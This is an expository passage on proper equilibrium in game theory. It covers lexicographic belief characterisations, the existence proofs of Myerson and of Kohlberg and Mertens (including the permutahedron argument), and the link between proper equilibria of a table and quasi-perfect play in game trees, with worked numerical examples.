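The list C, then R, then L has full support and makes M the row player's unique best choice. The game is symmetric, so the corresponding list for the column player (M, then B, then T) makes C the unique best choice. Therefore (M, C) is perfect.

However, they don't respect preferences. The column player is certain that the row player will play M, against which L gives 0 and R gives −7, so he prefers L to R. But the row player's list makes R infinitely more likely than L, as if the most damaging departure from C were the most probable. Putting L and R at the same level doesn't respect preferences either, because the preferred strategy has to come strictly first.

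No other list can support (M, C). If L appears before R, then every level before L's first appearance contains only C, so T and M tie there. At the level where L first appears, R is still absent, so T is strictly better than M. Any remaining list contains neither L nor R, so it lacks full support.

For (T, L), the row player's list L, C, R and the column player's list T, M, B satisfy every condition. Against L, the first level of the row player's list, T, M and B give payoffs of 1, 0 and −9. Based on that level alone, the row player prefers T to M and M to B, and the column player's list has them in that order.

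### Three or more players

In a two-player game, each player has only one opponent to form beliefs about, but with three players, players 1 and 2 may disagree about player 3, and player 1 may believe that the mistakes of players 2 and 3 are correlated. Myerson's definition rules out both possibilities, because each profile in the sequence of trembles gives every player one mixed strategy that all the others face, and the players randomise independently.

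Blume and colleagues therefore add two conditions for games with more than two players. The first is a common prior, which means that each player's list can be obtained from a single list over everybody's strategies by leaving out that player. The second is independence. Definitions of independence that are equivalent for a single distribution are not equivalent for a list. Requiring only that the first level be independent is too weak, and so is requiring that learning one opponent's choice never change a player's preferences about bets on the others. Perfect and proper equilibrium need **strong independence**, which means that for some sequence of weights shrinking to zero, the nested mixture makes the players' choices exactly independent at every step.

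The three-player game from the discussion of weak dominance shows what goes wrong without it. In that game, player 1's safe option pays 1 unless players 2 and 3 both slip, and the risky option pays 1 if neither slips or both do. Suppose that player 1's list is:

1. Neither slips.
2. Both slip.
3. Exactly one slips, with either equally likely.

The options tie at the first level and the risky one does better at the second. The list has full support, and it respects preferences because it places each player's slip after that player's intended choice. It can also be part of a common prior. Yet the equilibrium in which player 1 takes the risky option is not even perfect, because small independent trembles always make a double slip much less likely than a single one. If full support is required but neither of the added conditions is, lists characterise only the Nash equilibria in which no strategy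 is weakly dominated.

Govindan and Klumpp (2002), in *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs*, argue against starting with a single list over joint strategies. If players act independently, beliefs about their joint play should come from beliefs about each player separately. There is also no finite procedure for checking whether a joint list satisfies strong independence. Govindan and Klumpp instead start with one list for each player, shared by all of that player's opponents, and combine the lists by a product rule. Counting levels from zero, level k of the joint belief is the average of all combinations whose individual levels add up to k.

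In the example, players 2 and 3 each have a list with the intended choice at level 0 and the slip at level 1. At level 0 of the joint list, neither slips. At level 1, exactly one slips, and the safe option gives player 1 a payoff of 1 while the risky one gives 0. Both slip only at level 2, after player 1 has settled on the safe option. Moving one player's slip further down their list would not change this, because the double slip's level is the sum of the two individual slips' levels and therefore always comes after both.

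Govindan and Klumpp show that giving equal weight to the combinations at a level loses no generality. Any joint list that is independent in their sense, which is slightly narrower than strong independence, is equivalent to one that the rule generates. Proper equilibrium also requires that if one strategy does worse than another against the lists, the worse one first appears at a later level.

They also prove that lists of some fixed length are enough to test for perfect equilibrium, with the length depending only on the number of players and strategies. The original definition refers to infinitely many trembles, so nobody could check it directly. Callejas, Govindan and Pahl (2021), in *A Finite Characterization of Perfect Equilibria*, give an explicit length. Two levels are enough with two players, but the bound is enormous with more. For three players with two strategies each, their simplified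 formula allows about 10⁶⁰ levels before every strategy has appeared. They expect a better bound exists, since their proof uses results about arbitrary polynomials and expected payoffs are polynomials of a special kind.

### Mistakes or uncertainty?

Lists of beliefs suggest a reading of trembles that differs from Selten's. His idea, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) present it in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, was that people may come close to perfect rationality but never reach it, so there is always some chance of a mistake. On the other reading, trembles represent players' incomplete confidence about what the others will do, and nobody need ever make a mistake.

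If mistakes are real, a player with several moves should guard against their own later mistakes as well as other people's, but if trembles only express uncertainty about others, a player has no reason to doubt that they will carry out their own plans. This distinction makes no difference in a game written as a table, where each player chooses once, but it separates two refinements for game trees.

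Real mistakes would also have a definite size, so they would do more than break ties. Suppose Bottom always pays the row player 1, while Top pays 2 against Left and 0.999 against Right. The column player prefers Right if the row player chooses Bottom, and Left if the row player chooses Top. (Bottom, Right) is a strict equilibrium and therefore proper. But if the column player chose Left by mistake one time in a hundred, Top would pay about 1.009, and the row player should switch. Properness doesn't account for such mistakes because the trembles shrink to zero while the payoffs stay fixed. A ranked list gives the same answer, because the row player strictly prefers Bottom at the first level and never needs the second.

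So the mathematics fits the interpretation in terms of beliefs better. Under that interpretation, the ratio rule requires you to regard L as infinitely more plausible than R if you believe your opponent prefers L. It no longer has to assume that people take enormously more care to avoid slightly worse mistakes. The requirement is easier to defend when the opponent's preference is strong. When it is slight, anyone who thinks there is a small positive chance that the opponent's payoffs differ slightly from those in the table has little reason to find R *infinitely* less plausible.

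Independence is also harder to defend on this reading. It is natural to treat separate people's accidental mistakes as independent, but Hillas and Kohlberg use a three-player example to argue that beliefs about separate players need not be. Two of the players would do best by cooperating on a rewarding but risky plan, and each also has a safer option. The third player's best choice depends on which plan they adopt. Even if the first two choose separately, the third player may be unsure whether people in general tend to play safe. Learning that one of them had played safe would then make it more likely that the other had too. Requiring independent beliefs would therefore require the third player to be certain about how people play. Their argument concerns reasoning without an established equilibrium, where it has most force.

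### Without the equilibrium assumption

In a proper equilibrium of a two-player game, each player is certain of the other's list of beliefs and is right about it. Caution and respect for preferences don't require this. Schuhmacher (1999), in *Proper rationalizability and backward induction*, dropped the assumption that players know each other's beliefs but kept the trembles, so every player still makes worse mistakes far less often. Asheim (1999), in *Proper Consistency*, gives a version without trembles. A player must be cautious, ruling out none of the opponent's strategies, and must respect the opponent's preferences. A strategy is **properly rationalizable** if it is optimal for a player who meets both conditions, is certain that the opponent meets them, is certain that the opponent is certain of this, and so on. "Certain" here means that no level of the player's list allows for the contrary.

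Asheim proves that his definition and Schuhmacher's select the same strategies, so it doesn't matter here which reading of trembles we use. Every strategy that a player uses in a proper equilibrium is properly rationalizable, and every game has a proper equilibrium, so every player has at least one properly rationalizable strategy. *An algorithm for proper rationalizability* (Perea, 2011) shows how to compute all of these strategies in any finite game.

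Sometimes the two conditions settle everything. The following game comes from Blume and colleagues, with the strategies renamed:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **c** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

(a, x), (b, y) and (c, z) are all Nash equilibria. In Asheim's argument, a cautious row player prefers b to a because b weakly dominates a, and by symmetry a cautious column player prefers y to x. The row player respects this preference and so must consider y infinitely more likely than x. Strategy c yields 1 less than a against x, but 1 more against y and 2 more against z, so the row player also prefers c to a. By the same reasoning, the column player prefers z to x, and the row player must consider z infinitely more likely than x. Strategy c yields 1 less than b against x, the same against y and 1 more against z, so the row player prefers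 c to b. Only c and z are therefore properly rationalizable, and the argument does not assume that either player knows the other's beliefs.

Permissibility is a weaker concept that relates to perfect equilibrium roughly as proper rationalizability relates to proper equilibrium. According to *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (2018), it keeps caution but replaces respect for preferences with a belief, at the first level only, that the opponent is rational. In this game it eliminates only a and x, because the row player need not rank the column player's inferior strategies.

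In other games the equilibrium assumption does matter. Asheim simplifies a trading game that other researchers had used in experiments. Three states are equally likely, and trade takes place only if both players accept. If they trade in state A, player 1 loses nine and player 2 gains nine. In state B, player 1 gains six and player 2 loses six. In state C, player 1 loses three and player 2 gains three. Player 1 learns only whether the state is A, and player 2 learns only whether it is C.

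There is a simple argument that trade will never happen. Player 1 should refuse in A, where trade can only bring a loss. Player 2 should therefore refuse when told that the state is not C, because trade would then occur only in B, where player 2 loses. So player 1 should also refuse when told that the state is not A, because trade would then occur only in C.

Ranking mistakes by how much they hurt the player complicates this. Suppose player 2 accepts only in C. Player 1 then loses nothing by mistakenly accepting in A, where player 2 refuses, but loses an average of one by mistakenly accepting in B or C, because trade goes ahead in C. Player 2 therefore expects the mistake in A to be more likely, and does better to accept when told that the state is not C. In the unique proper equilibrium, player 1 always refuses, so there is still no trade, and player 2 always accepts in C and accepts one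 time in five otherwise. At that frequency player 1 loses the same amount from either mistake, so the ratio rule no longer ranks them.

Proper rationalizability does allow trade. Player 2 may always accept if player 2 believes that player 1's more likely mistake is to accept in A. If player 1 is certain that player 2 always accepts, player 1 does best to accept whenever the state is not A, for an average gain of one. Both beliefs are cautious and respect the other player's preferences, but player 2 wrongly expects player 1 to refuse in every state. When these two players meet, they trade in B and C.

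## How is an epsilon-proper best response built, and why does a proper equilibrium always exist?

In a proper equilibrium, the players' trembles must be consistent with one another. Player 1's ranking of strategies depends on which mistakes player 2 makes more often, which in turn depends on how player 2 ranks strategies given player 1's mistakes. The definition alone does not guarantee that a consistent profile exists, but Myerson proved in 1978 that every finite game has one, and Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens gave a second proof in 1986. Both proofs start from the problem of a single player who faces fixed strategies of the others.

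### Sorting the strategies

Once the others' strategies are fixed, each of the player's m pure strategies has a definite expected payoff. Call these payoffs v₁, …, vₘ. An ε-proper best response gives the strategies positive probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that obey the ratio rule, which for two strategies s and t now reads:

if vₛ < vₜ, then pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ.

*The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives two numbered definitions of the term. The first has the ratio reversed, so it limits the better strategy instead of the worse one. The second is correct.

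A simple way to find such a list is to sort the strategies from best to worst, give them weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, and divide each weight by the sum. If the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1, and ε is 0.1, the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01 add up to 1.11, so the probabilities are about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. Each strategy has ε times the probability of the one ranked just above it, and an even smaller fraction of those further up, so the list satisfies the ratio rule for every pair.

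Zhang and colleagues call the result the Kohlberg–Mertens best response. It is easy to compute when the list of strategies is short enough to sort, but a large game tree may have far too many.

Trembling lowers the player's expected payoff. The best strategy alone would earn 5, while the sorted list earns about 4.78, or about 4.98 when ε is 0.01.

Other lists also work, because the rule sets upper limits on the probabilities of inferior strategies and the player may tremble less than the recipe prescribes. For the same payoffs, the probabilities 0.95, 0.046 and 0.004 are also an ε-proper best response. When there are no ties, the sorted list puts the most total probability on inferior strategies. Here the second strategy can have at most 0.1 times the probability of the first and the third at most 0.01 times, so the first must have at least 1/1.11, or about 0.901.

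### When strategies tie

Now let the payoffs be 5, 5 and 1. The recipe has to put one of the two best strategies first, and either choice is valid. Since the rule leaves ties free, the only conditions are that p₃ be positive and at most a tenth of both p₁ and p₂. All of these lists qualify:

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, first strategy on top | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Sorted, second strategy on top | 0.090 | 0.901 | 0.009 |
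| Average of the two sorted lists | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| Equal, with the largest possible tremble | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| Unequal, with a small tremble | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |

Plotted as points, the valid lists fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.476, 0.476, 0.048). The side joining the first two corners is missing because p₃ would be zero there.

For any fixed payoffs, the set of valid lists is convex, which means that any weighted average of two valid lists is also valid. The ratio rule is one linear inequality, pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ, for each pair of strategies with different payoffs. If two lists satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted average of them, and its entries are positive because both lists' entries are.

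Without these averages, some games would have no ε-proper equilibrium. In the uneven version of matching pennies, where matching on heads has a higher payoff than matching on tails, the opponent has to show heads one third of the time. If the opponent could use only sorted lists, again with ε at 0.1, it would show heads with probability 0.909 or 0.091. At 0.909, the matcher mostly shows heads, so the opponent should switch to mostly tails. At 0.091, the matcher mostly shows tails, so the opponent should switch back. When the opponent is indifferent, averages of the two lists are also valid, and one of them has heads one third of the time.

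### The permutahedron

Kohlberg and Mertens found a way to get the ranking without imposing it as a rule. Take the sorted list of probabilities for m strategies,

(1, ε, ε², …, εᵐ⁻¹) / (1 + ε + … + εᵐ⁻¹),

and write down all m! ways of assigning its entries to the strategies. Each assignment is a point, and the **permutahedron** is the convex hull of these points, that is, the set of all their weighted averages. Every point in it has full support, since no entry of the list is zero.

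With two strategies, the permutahedron is a line segment on which each strategy has a probability between ε/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 + ε). With three, it is a hexagon. If ε is 0.1, the hexagon's corners are the six orderings of 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009, and it contains exactly the mixed strategies whose probabilities all lie between 0.009 and 0.901.

A similar description holds for any number of strategies. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, use a theorem of Rado's, which states that a mixed strategy belongs to the permutahedron exactly when every group of k strategies has total probability at least the sum of the k smallest entries in the list. With m strategies, this gives 2ᵐ − 2 inequalities, one for each group except the empty one and the full one.

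If a player may choose any point in the permutahedron, every point that maximises their expected payoff obeys the ratio rule. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) proves this in a few lines by swapping two probabilities.

Start with the corners. Let s be a worse strategy than t, so that vₛ < vₜ, and suppose that some corner gives s a higher probability than t. Swapping the two probabilities leads to another corner, because the corners include every ordering. The swap raises the expected payoff by

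(vₜ − vₛ)(pₛ − pₜ),

which is positive, since both factors are. The first corner was therefore not a maximiser. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, for example, the corner (0.090, 0.901, 0.009) earns about 3.16, and swapping the first two entries raises this to 4.78.

Every maximising corner therefore gives t a higher probability than s. Its entries are different powers of ε divided by the same sum, so the smaller of the two is at most ε times the larger, and pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ.

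A maximiser need not be a corner, but expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so every maximiser is an average of maximising corners. These corners all satisfy pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ, and averaging preserves the inequality, which completes the proof. The argument also covers ties. When two strategies have the same payoff, swapping their probabilities does not change the expected payoff, so the maximisers include both orderings and every mixture of them.

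The converse is false, because maximising over the permutahedron finds only some of the ε-proper best responses. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the sorted list is the only maximiser, but (0.95, 0.046, 0.004) is also an ε-proper best response and lies outside the hexagon. With payoffs of 5, 5 and 1, the maximisers form the segment between the two sorted lists. They all give the third strategy a probability of 0.009, although the ratio rule allows any positive probability up to 0.048, depending on the other two probabilities.

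### Myerson's proof

The first step of Myerson's proof is to show that an ε-proper equilibrium exists for any ε between 0 and 1. For this he used a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. It concerns a rule F that assigns to each point x of a set K a set F(x) of points in K. If K is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, and F meets three conditions, then some point x belongs to its own F(x). Such a point is called a fixed point.

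- F(x) is never empty.
- F(x) is always convex.
- F has a closed graph: if points xₖ converge to x, and points yₖ in F(xₖ) converge to y, then y is in F(x).

Here x is a profile of mixed strategies, and F(x) should contain the profiles in which every player plays an ε-proper best response to x. But the full-support profiles do not form a closed set, because a sequence of positive probabilities can converge to zero. Myerson therefore required each of a player's m strategies to have probability at least εᵐ/m. Hansen and Lund's *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* uses the same lower bound and traces it to his proof. K is the set of profiles that satisfy this bound, and F(x) contains the profiles in K that satisfy the ratio rule for the payoffs at x.

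F(x) is never empty because every probability in the sorted list is above the floor. The smallest is εᵐ⁻¹ divided by a sum of m terms, none of which exceeds 1, so it is at least εᵐ⁻¹/m. With three strategies and ε at 0.1, the floor is about 0.0003 and the smallest probability is about 0.009. A floor of ε would be too high, since payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 force the third strategy's probability down to about 0.009 or less.

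F(x) is convex for the reason given earlier: at a fixed x, the ratio rule and the floor are both sets of linear inequalities.

Ties matter for the closed-graph condition. Suppose the profiles xₖ converge to x, and valid answers yₖ to them converge to y. If s is worse than t for some player at x, it is also worse at xₖ once k is large, because expected payoffs are continuous. Each such yₖ satisfies pₛ ≤ ε · pₜ, so y does too. If s and t tie at x, y doesn't have to satisfy any inequality between them, even if one was strictly better all along the sequence. The set of valid answers can therefore suddenly grow at a tie, but it can't suddenly shrink.

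Kakutani's theorem gives a profile in which every player plays an ε-proper best response to that same profile. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021), which is about computing such points, notes that any fixed point of Myerson's map is an ε-proper equilibrium. This holds in the original game, which has no floor, because the definition requires only that every probability be positive. If Myerson had set the floor at zero, the theorem would still have given a fixed point, but it could have been an implausible Nash equilibrium such as (B, R) in his 3×3 game, which satisfies the ratio rule when zero probabilities are allowed.

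The second step takes ε to zero. We choose one ε-proper equilibrium for each of ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game form a closed and bounded set, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile in that set. This limit is a proper equilibrium by definition.

The proof doesn't show which proper equilibrium the limit is, and different subsequences may have different limits. An ε-proper equilibrium for a fixed small ε also need not be close to a proper one. Myerson's 3×3 game gives an example if the row player's payoff at (T, R) and the column player's payoff at (B, L) are both changed from −9 to −1,007. If ε is 0.01 and M, T and B have probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε², as do C, L and R, the row player's payoffs are about −0.0007 from M, −0.09 from T and −7.02 from B. By symmetry the column player's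 payoffs have the same order, so the profile is ε-proper, and it puts about 99% of each player's probability on M or C. But (M, C) is not proper, because T does better than M once R is less than a thousandth as likely as L, which the ratio rule guarantees when ε is below 0.001.

Hansen and Lund show that a small enough ε always avoids this problem. For any game and any distance γ, there is an ε such that every ε-proper equilibrium lies within γ of a proper one. Otherwise, some sequence of ε-proper equilibria with ε going to zero would stay more than γ away from every proper equilibrium. A subsequence would converge to a proper equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

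### Smoothing the jumps

Hansen and Lund also prove existence without Kakutani's theorem. They use Brouwer's simpler theorem that every continuous function from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. To apply it, they need a single answer for each list of payoffs, and that answer must change continuously with the payoffs.

The procedure starts by giving each strategy the same probability. In each round, it cuts every strategy's probability to at most ε times the probability that each better strategy had before the round. After the last cut, it rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and ε at 0.1, the probabilities go from 0.333 each to (0.333, 0.033, 0.033) and then to (0.333, 0.033, 0.003), which rescales to the sorted list, (0.901, 0.090, 0.009). With payoffs of 5, 5 and 1, the result is (0.476, 0.476, 0.048).

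This gives a single answer even for ties, but a small change in payoffs can change that answer abruptly. If the second payoff falls from 5 to 4.999, the second strategy's probability drops from 0.476 to 0.090. Hansen and Lund prevent this by making the full cut only when the payoff gap is at least some δ > 0, and a partial cut proportional to the gap when it is smaller. They also show that, for small ε, 2m² rounds are enough for the ratio rule to hold with √ε in place of ε, so they use ε² for the cuts to end up with ε.

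For each δ, Brouwer's theorem gives a profile that satisfies the ratio rule wherever the payoff gap is at least δ. As δ goes to zero, a subsequence of these profiles converges. The floor keeps every probability positive in the limit. If two strategies have different payoffs in the limit, the gap between them exceeds δ once δ is small enough, so the ratio rule also holds in the limit. The limit is therefore an ε-proper equilibrium, and letting ε go to zero gives a proper equilibrium, as before.

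### Kohlberg and Mertens's proof

Kohlberg and Mertens reduce the first step to Nash's theorem. They replace the original game with an auxiliary one in which each player chooses an ordering of their strategies. Choosing an ordering means playing the original strategies with probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on, in that order. A player with m strategies has m! orderings, so the auxiliary game is finite and has a Nash equilibrium.

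The 2×2 game in which both players get 1 at (Up, Left) and 0 everywhere else makes a small example. Each player has two orderings. With ε at 0.1, a player who puts Up first plays Up with probability 10/11 and Down with probability 1/11. Both players' payoff in the auxiliary game is the probability of (Up, Left):

| | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| **Up first** | 0.826 | 0.083 |
| **Down first** | 0.083 | 0.008 |

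Putting Up first earns ten times as much as putting Down first, whatever the column player does, so no equilibrium of the auxiliary game corresponds to (Down, Right). In the only Nash equilibrium, both players put their better strategy first, and the resulting play converges to (Up, Left) as ε goes to zero.

A player who randomises over orderings plays a point of the permutahedron, and every point of the permutahedron can be reached this way. In a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game, each player's point therefore maximises that player's expected payoff over the permutahedron, given the others' points. By the swapping argument, each player's point is then an ε-proper best response to the others' points. As *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) states, a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game corresponds to an ε-proper equilibrium of the original game. The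 compactness argument then gives a proper equilibrium.

Players can still randomise between tied strategies as much as they need to. In the uneven matching pennies game with ε at 0.1, the opponent puts heads first with probability 8/27 and tails first otherwise, and so plays heads exactly one third of the time. Ganzfried shows that any mixed strategy q is a limit of points in the permutahedra as ε goes to zero. For each strategy s, the player picks one ordering that puts s first and uses it with probability q(s). As ε shrinks, the trembles in each ordering vanish and the resulting mixture converges to q.

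The proof works for any number of players, and it reduces finding an ε-proper equilibrium to finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Listing the orderings of a player's strategies quickly becomes impractical, since ten strategies have 3,628,800 orderings. But the players can choose points in the permutahedron directly, and for ten strategies Rado's description needs only 1,022 inequalities. Some algorithms use even more compact descriptions.

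The construction can miss some proper equilibria, because it uses only some of the ε-proper best responses. In the earlier game, player 1 insures against a slip by player 2 or by player 3, and slipping lowers player 2's payoff but doesn't affect player 3's. Suppose that insurance against player 3 now pays 2 instead of 1. It is still a proper equilibrium for player 1 to insure against player 2 while neither of the others intends to slip. The same trembles support it, with player 3 slipping with probability ε² and player 2 with probability about ε.

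The permutahedron rules out such a small tremble by player 3, because it gives each of player 3's strategies a probability of at least ε/(1 + ε). Player 2 slips with exactly that probability, so insuring against player 3 always yields at least twice as much as insuring against player 2. Player 1 therefore doesn't insure against player 2 in any limit of the auxiliary game's equilibria. Hansen and Lund accordingly describe the equilibria that come from Kohlberg and Mertens's proof as a refinement of proper equilibrium.

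## Why does a proper equilibrium of the table give sensible play in the game tree?

Selten introduced trembles to eliminate foolish plans for parts of a game tree that play never reaches. Myerson's definition instead ranks complete plans in a table, which doesn't show who moves first or who observes what. Even so, van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table leads to sensible play in every tree with that table, and Kohlberg and Mertens published a similar result in 1986. A perfect equilibrium of a table may not lead to sensible play in all of those trees.

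### A perfect equilibrium that fails in the tree

In an example of van Damme's, player 1 first decides whether to quit or stay. Quitting ends the game with 2 for each player. If player 1 stays, both players learn this and then choose simultaneously, player 1 between Top and Bottom and player 2 between Left and Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Quit** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Stay, then Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
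| **Stay, then Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Once player 1 has stayed, Top is better than Bottom whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore expect Top and choose Left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 from staying. The only equilibrium consistent with this reasoning has player 1 stay and choose Top and player 2 choose Left.

(Quit, Right) is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is perfect in the table. Suppose player 1 means to quit but chooses each of the other two plans by mistake with probability ε. For player 2, Right is better than Left by 2 against Bottom and worse by 1 against Top. The two mistakes are equally likely, so player 2 does better with Right. If player 2 chooses Left by mistake with probability ε, Top gives player 1 1 + 2ε, so quitting is the best response for ε below one half.

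The 3 in the bottom right corner could be any number x above 1. Right is then better if Bottom is more than 1/(x − 1) times as likely as Top. If x is 1.01, Bottom has to be more than 100 times as likely as Top, which the definition of perfect equilibrium still allows.

Quitting strictly dominates Bottom, since quitting always gives 2 and Bottom always gives 0. Without Bottom, Left would weakly dominate Right and (Quit, Right) would not be perfect. As with Blunder in the entry game, a bad equilibrium is perfect only because the game includes a plan that no sensible player would use.

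Player 1 is much less likely to play Top or Bottom by mistake than to quit, but player 2's move matters only if player 1 has stayed. If the two mistakes are equally likely, Bottom is then as likely as Top, although it is plainly the worse move. Top always gives player 1 more than Bottom, so the ratio rule limits Bottom to at most ε times the probability of Top. This makes Left better for player 2 once ε is below one half, or below 1/(x − 1) in the general case, so (Quit, Right) is not proper.

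### Sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium

Players in a tree can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game starts. A **behavior strategy** picks a move at random at each information set. If no player ever forgets what they knew or did, a condition called perfect recall, then by a theorem of Harold Kuhn's every mixed strategy has a behavior strategy that leads to the same outcomes. For a mixed strategy with full support, the probability of move c at information set h is

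The probability of choosing c at h is the total probability of the plans that allow play to reach h and choose c there, divided by the total probability of the plans that allow play to reach h.

In the game above, the equal mistakes induce Bottom with probability ε/2ε, or one half.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced **sequential equilibrium** in 1982. It consists of a behavior strategy for each player and a system of beliefs, which assigns probabilities to the points in each information set. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there and the others' strategies. The beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives along some sequence of fully mixed behavior strategies converging to the equilibrium strategies. (Quit, Right) is not a sequential equilibrium, because Top is player 1's only optimal move after staying,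 so player 2 must believe that player 1 chose Top and respond with Left.

Sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to form beliefs and requires optimal play only in the limit. Therefore, when all players move once and simultaneously, every Nash equilibrium is sequential, including (Down, Right) in the 2×2 game where Down is weakly dominated.

Van Damme's **quasi-perfect equilibrium** also requires optimal play along the sequence. Let b be a profile of fully mixed behavior strategies. For a move c at information set h, let K(c) be the player's expected payoff from h onwards if they choose c and then play as well as possible, while the others follow b, mistakes included. The profile b is ε-quasi-perfect if every move whose K is below the highest K at its information set has probability at most ε. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

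Because K(c) is calculated using the best continuation, players allow for the others' mistakes but trust themselves to carry out their own plans. This fits the reading of trembles as uncertainty about other people. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential and never uses a strategy that is weakly dominated in the table.

**Quasi-proper equilibrium**, also due to van Damme, replaces the bound of ε with Myerson's ratio rule: if K(c) < K(d), the probability of c is at most ε times that of d. Hansen and Lund note that the two concepts coincide when every choice in the tree is between two moves. With three or more moves, only quasi-proper equilibrium requires a worse inferior move to be much less likely than a better one.

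### From the table to the tree

A proper equilibrium of a table induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with perfect recall that has this table. Kohlberg and Mertens proved a version of this theorem with "sequential" in place of "quasi-perfect".

To prove it, let σ be an ε-proper equilibrium of the table and let b be the behavior strategies that σ induces in the tree. Take two moves c and d at an information set h of player i, with K(c) < K(d). We need to show that c is much less likely than d under b.

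1. Let s be any plan that allows play to reach h and chooses c there. Build a new plan s′ by choosing d at h instead, following the best continuation after d, and leaving every other move as it was.
2. The two plans give the same result unless play reaches h. If play does reach h, s gives player i at most K(c) on average, while s′ gives K(d). Play reaches h with positive probability because all the others' strategies have full support. So s′ has a strictly higher expected payoff than s.
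3. Since σ is ε-proper, σᵢ(s) ≤ ε · σᵢ(s′).
4. Add up these inequalities over all plans s that reach h and choose c. Several of them may lead to the same s′, but no more than N, the number of player i's plans. The plans that choose c therefore have at most Nε times the total probability of those that choose d. Dividing both totals by the probability of all plans that reach h gives b(c) ≤ Nε · b(d).

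N depends only on the game, so Nε goes to zero as ε does. Any limit of these behavior strategies is therefore quasi-perfect. The inequality holds for every pair of moves with different values of K, so the limit is also quasi-proper.

The second step uses perfect recall, which ensures that player i's own earlier moves give no reason to favor one point in h over another. K(c) is therefore the same whichever plan s we start from. Hillas points out that the theorem is false without perfect recall.

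The first step has to change the moves after h as well as the move at h. Suppose a player can take 1 now or go on to a choice between 2 and 0. The plan "take 1, but choose 0 if I ever go on" has a payoff of 1. Changing only the first move lowers the payoff to 0, while changing both moves raises it to 2, so the proof needs to compare the original plan with the one that changes both. In his short sketch of the proof, Van Damme mentions only plans that differ at h, which is enough if the player has no later move.

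A quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, with beliefs given by the limits, as ε goes to zero, of the beliefs that b induces at each information set. If c is worse than d under the limiting beliefs, it is also worse when ε is small enough, because expected payoffs are continuous. The probability of c is then at most ε, so it is zero in the limit.

The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether a table leaves out something that matters. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, Selten held that it does, so two trees with the same table can be fundamentally different games. They answer that a player who has to decide everything in advance can consider every issue that would come up during play, and has the same incentives. The theorem supports them as far as reasoning backwards from the end of the tree is concerned, because one proper equilibrium of the table gives a sequential equilibrium of every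 tree with that table.

The trees must have the same table, apart from exact copies of a plan. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) uses a more demanding requirement, that a solution should include a sequential equilibrium of every tree whose table is the same after we delete redundant strategies, meaning those that duplicate a mixture of others. Proper equilibrium doesn't guarantee this.

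### Does good play in the trees imply properness?

A quasi-perfect equilibrium of a single tree need not be proper. Hillas illustrates this with van Damme's game, which has the rows High, Low and Out. In that game (Out, Right) is not proper, because Right is a best response only if Low is at least as likely a mistake as High, and properness requires Low to be a far less likely mistake than High.

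The same game can be drawn as a tree in which the row player first decides whether to choose High, and otherwise chooses between Low and Out. The column player moves after High or Low without knowing which was chosen. In this tree (Out, Right) is quasi-perfect. High is a mistake at the first move, since it yields about 1 while continuing and choosing Out yields 2. Low is a mistake at the second move. Because the two mistakes occur at different information sets, the definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium doesn't restrict their relative probabilities. If the row player chooses High one time in 10,000 and Low one time in 100, the column player should choose Right.

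In a second tree, the row player first chooses between Out and In, and after In chooses between High and Low. The table is the same apart from a duplicated plan, but High and Low now belong to one information set. High is better than Low against Right, so Low gets probability at most ε at that information set. The column player then prefers Left, and (Out, Right) is no longer quasi-perfect.

The redrawing changes only the order in which the row player makes their own decisions, and that order seems irrelevant to every player. Hillas found that the same device worked in every published example he knew of. These examples suggested that an equilibrium is proper if it is quasi-perfect in *every* tree with its table, and Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured this in an early version of their chapter.

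The conjecture is false. The earlier game with four rows and five columns is a counterexample, in which (A, V) is not proper. The proof that (A, V) is not proper needed Y to be rarer than both W and X, which makes B the row player's most likely mistake and Z a better choice than V.

No tree makes Y rarer than both W and X for certain. Suppose, for instance, that the row player makes a single choice and that the column player decides in stages: V or not, then Z or not, then W or not, and finally X or Y. Let the row player choose C with probability ε, B with ε² and D with ε³. The following slips are then all small enough for an ε-quasi-perfect profile:

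| Column player's decision | Better move | Probability of the other move |
|---|---|---|
| V or go on | V | ε |
| Z or go on | Go on | ε² |
| W or go on | Go on | ε² |
| X or Y | X | ε |

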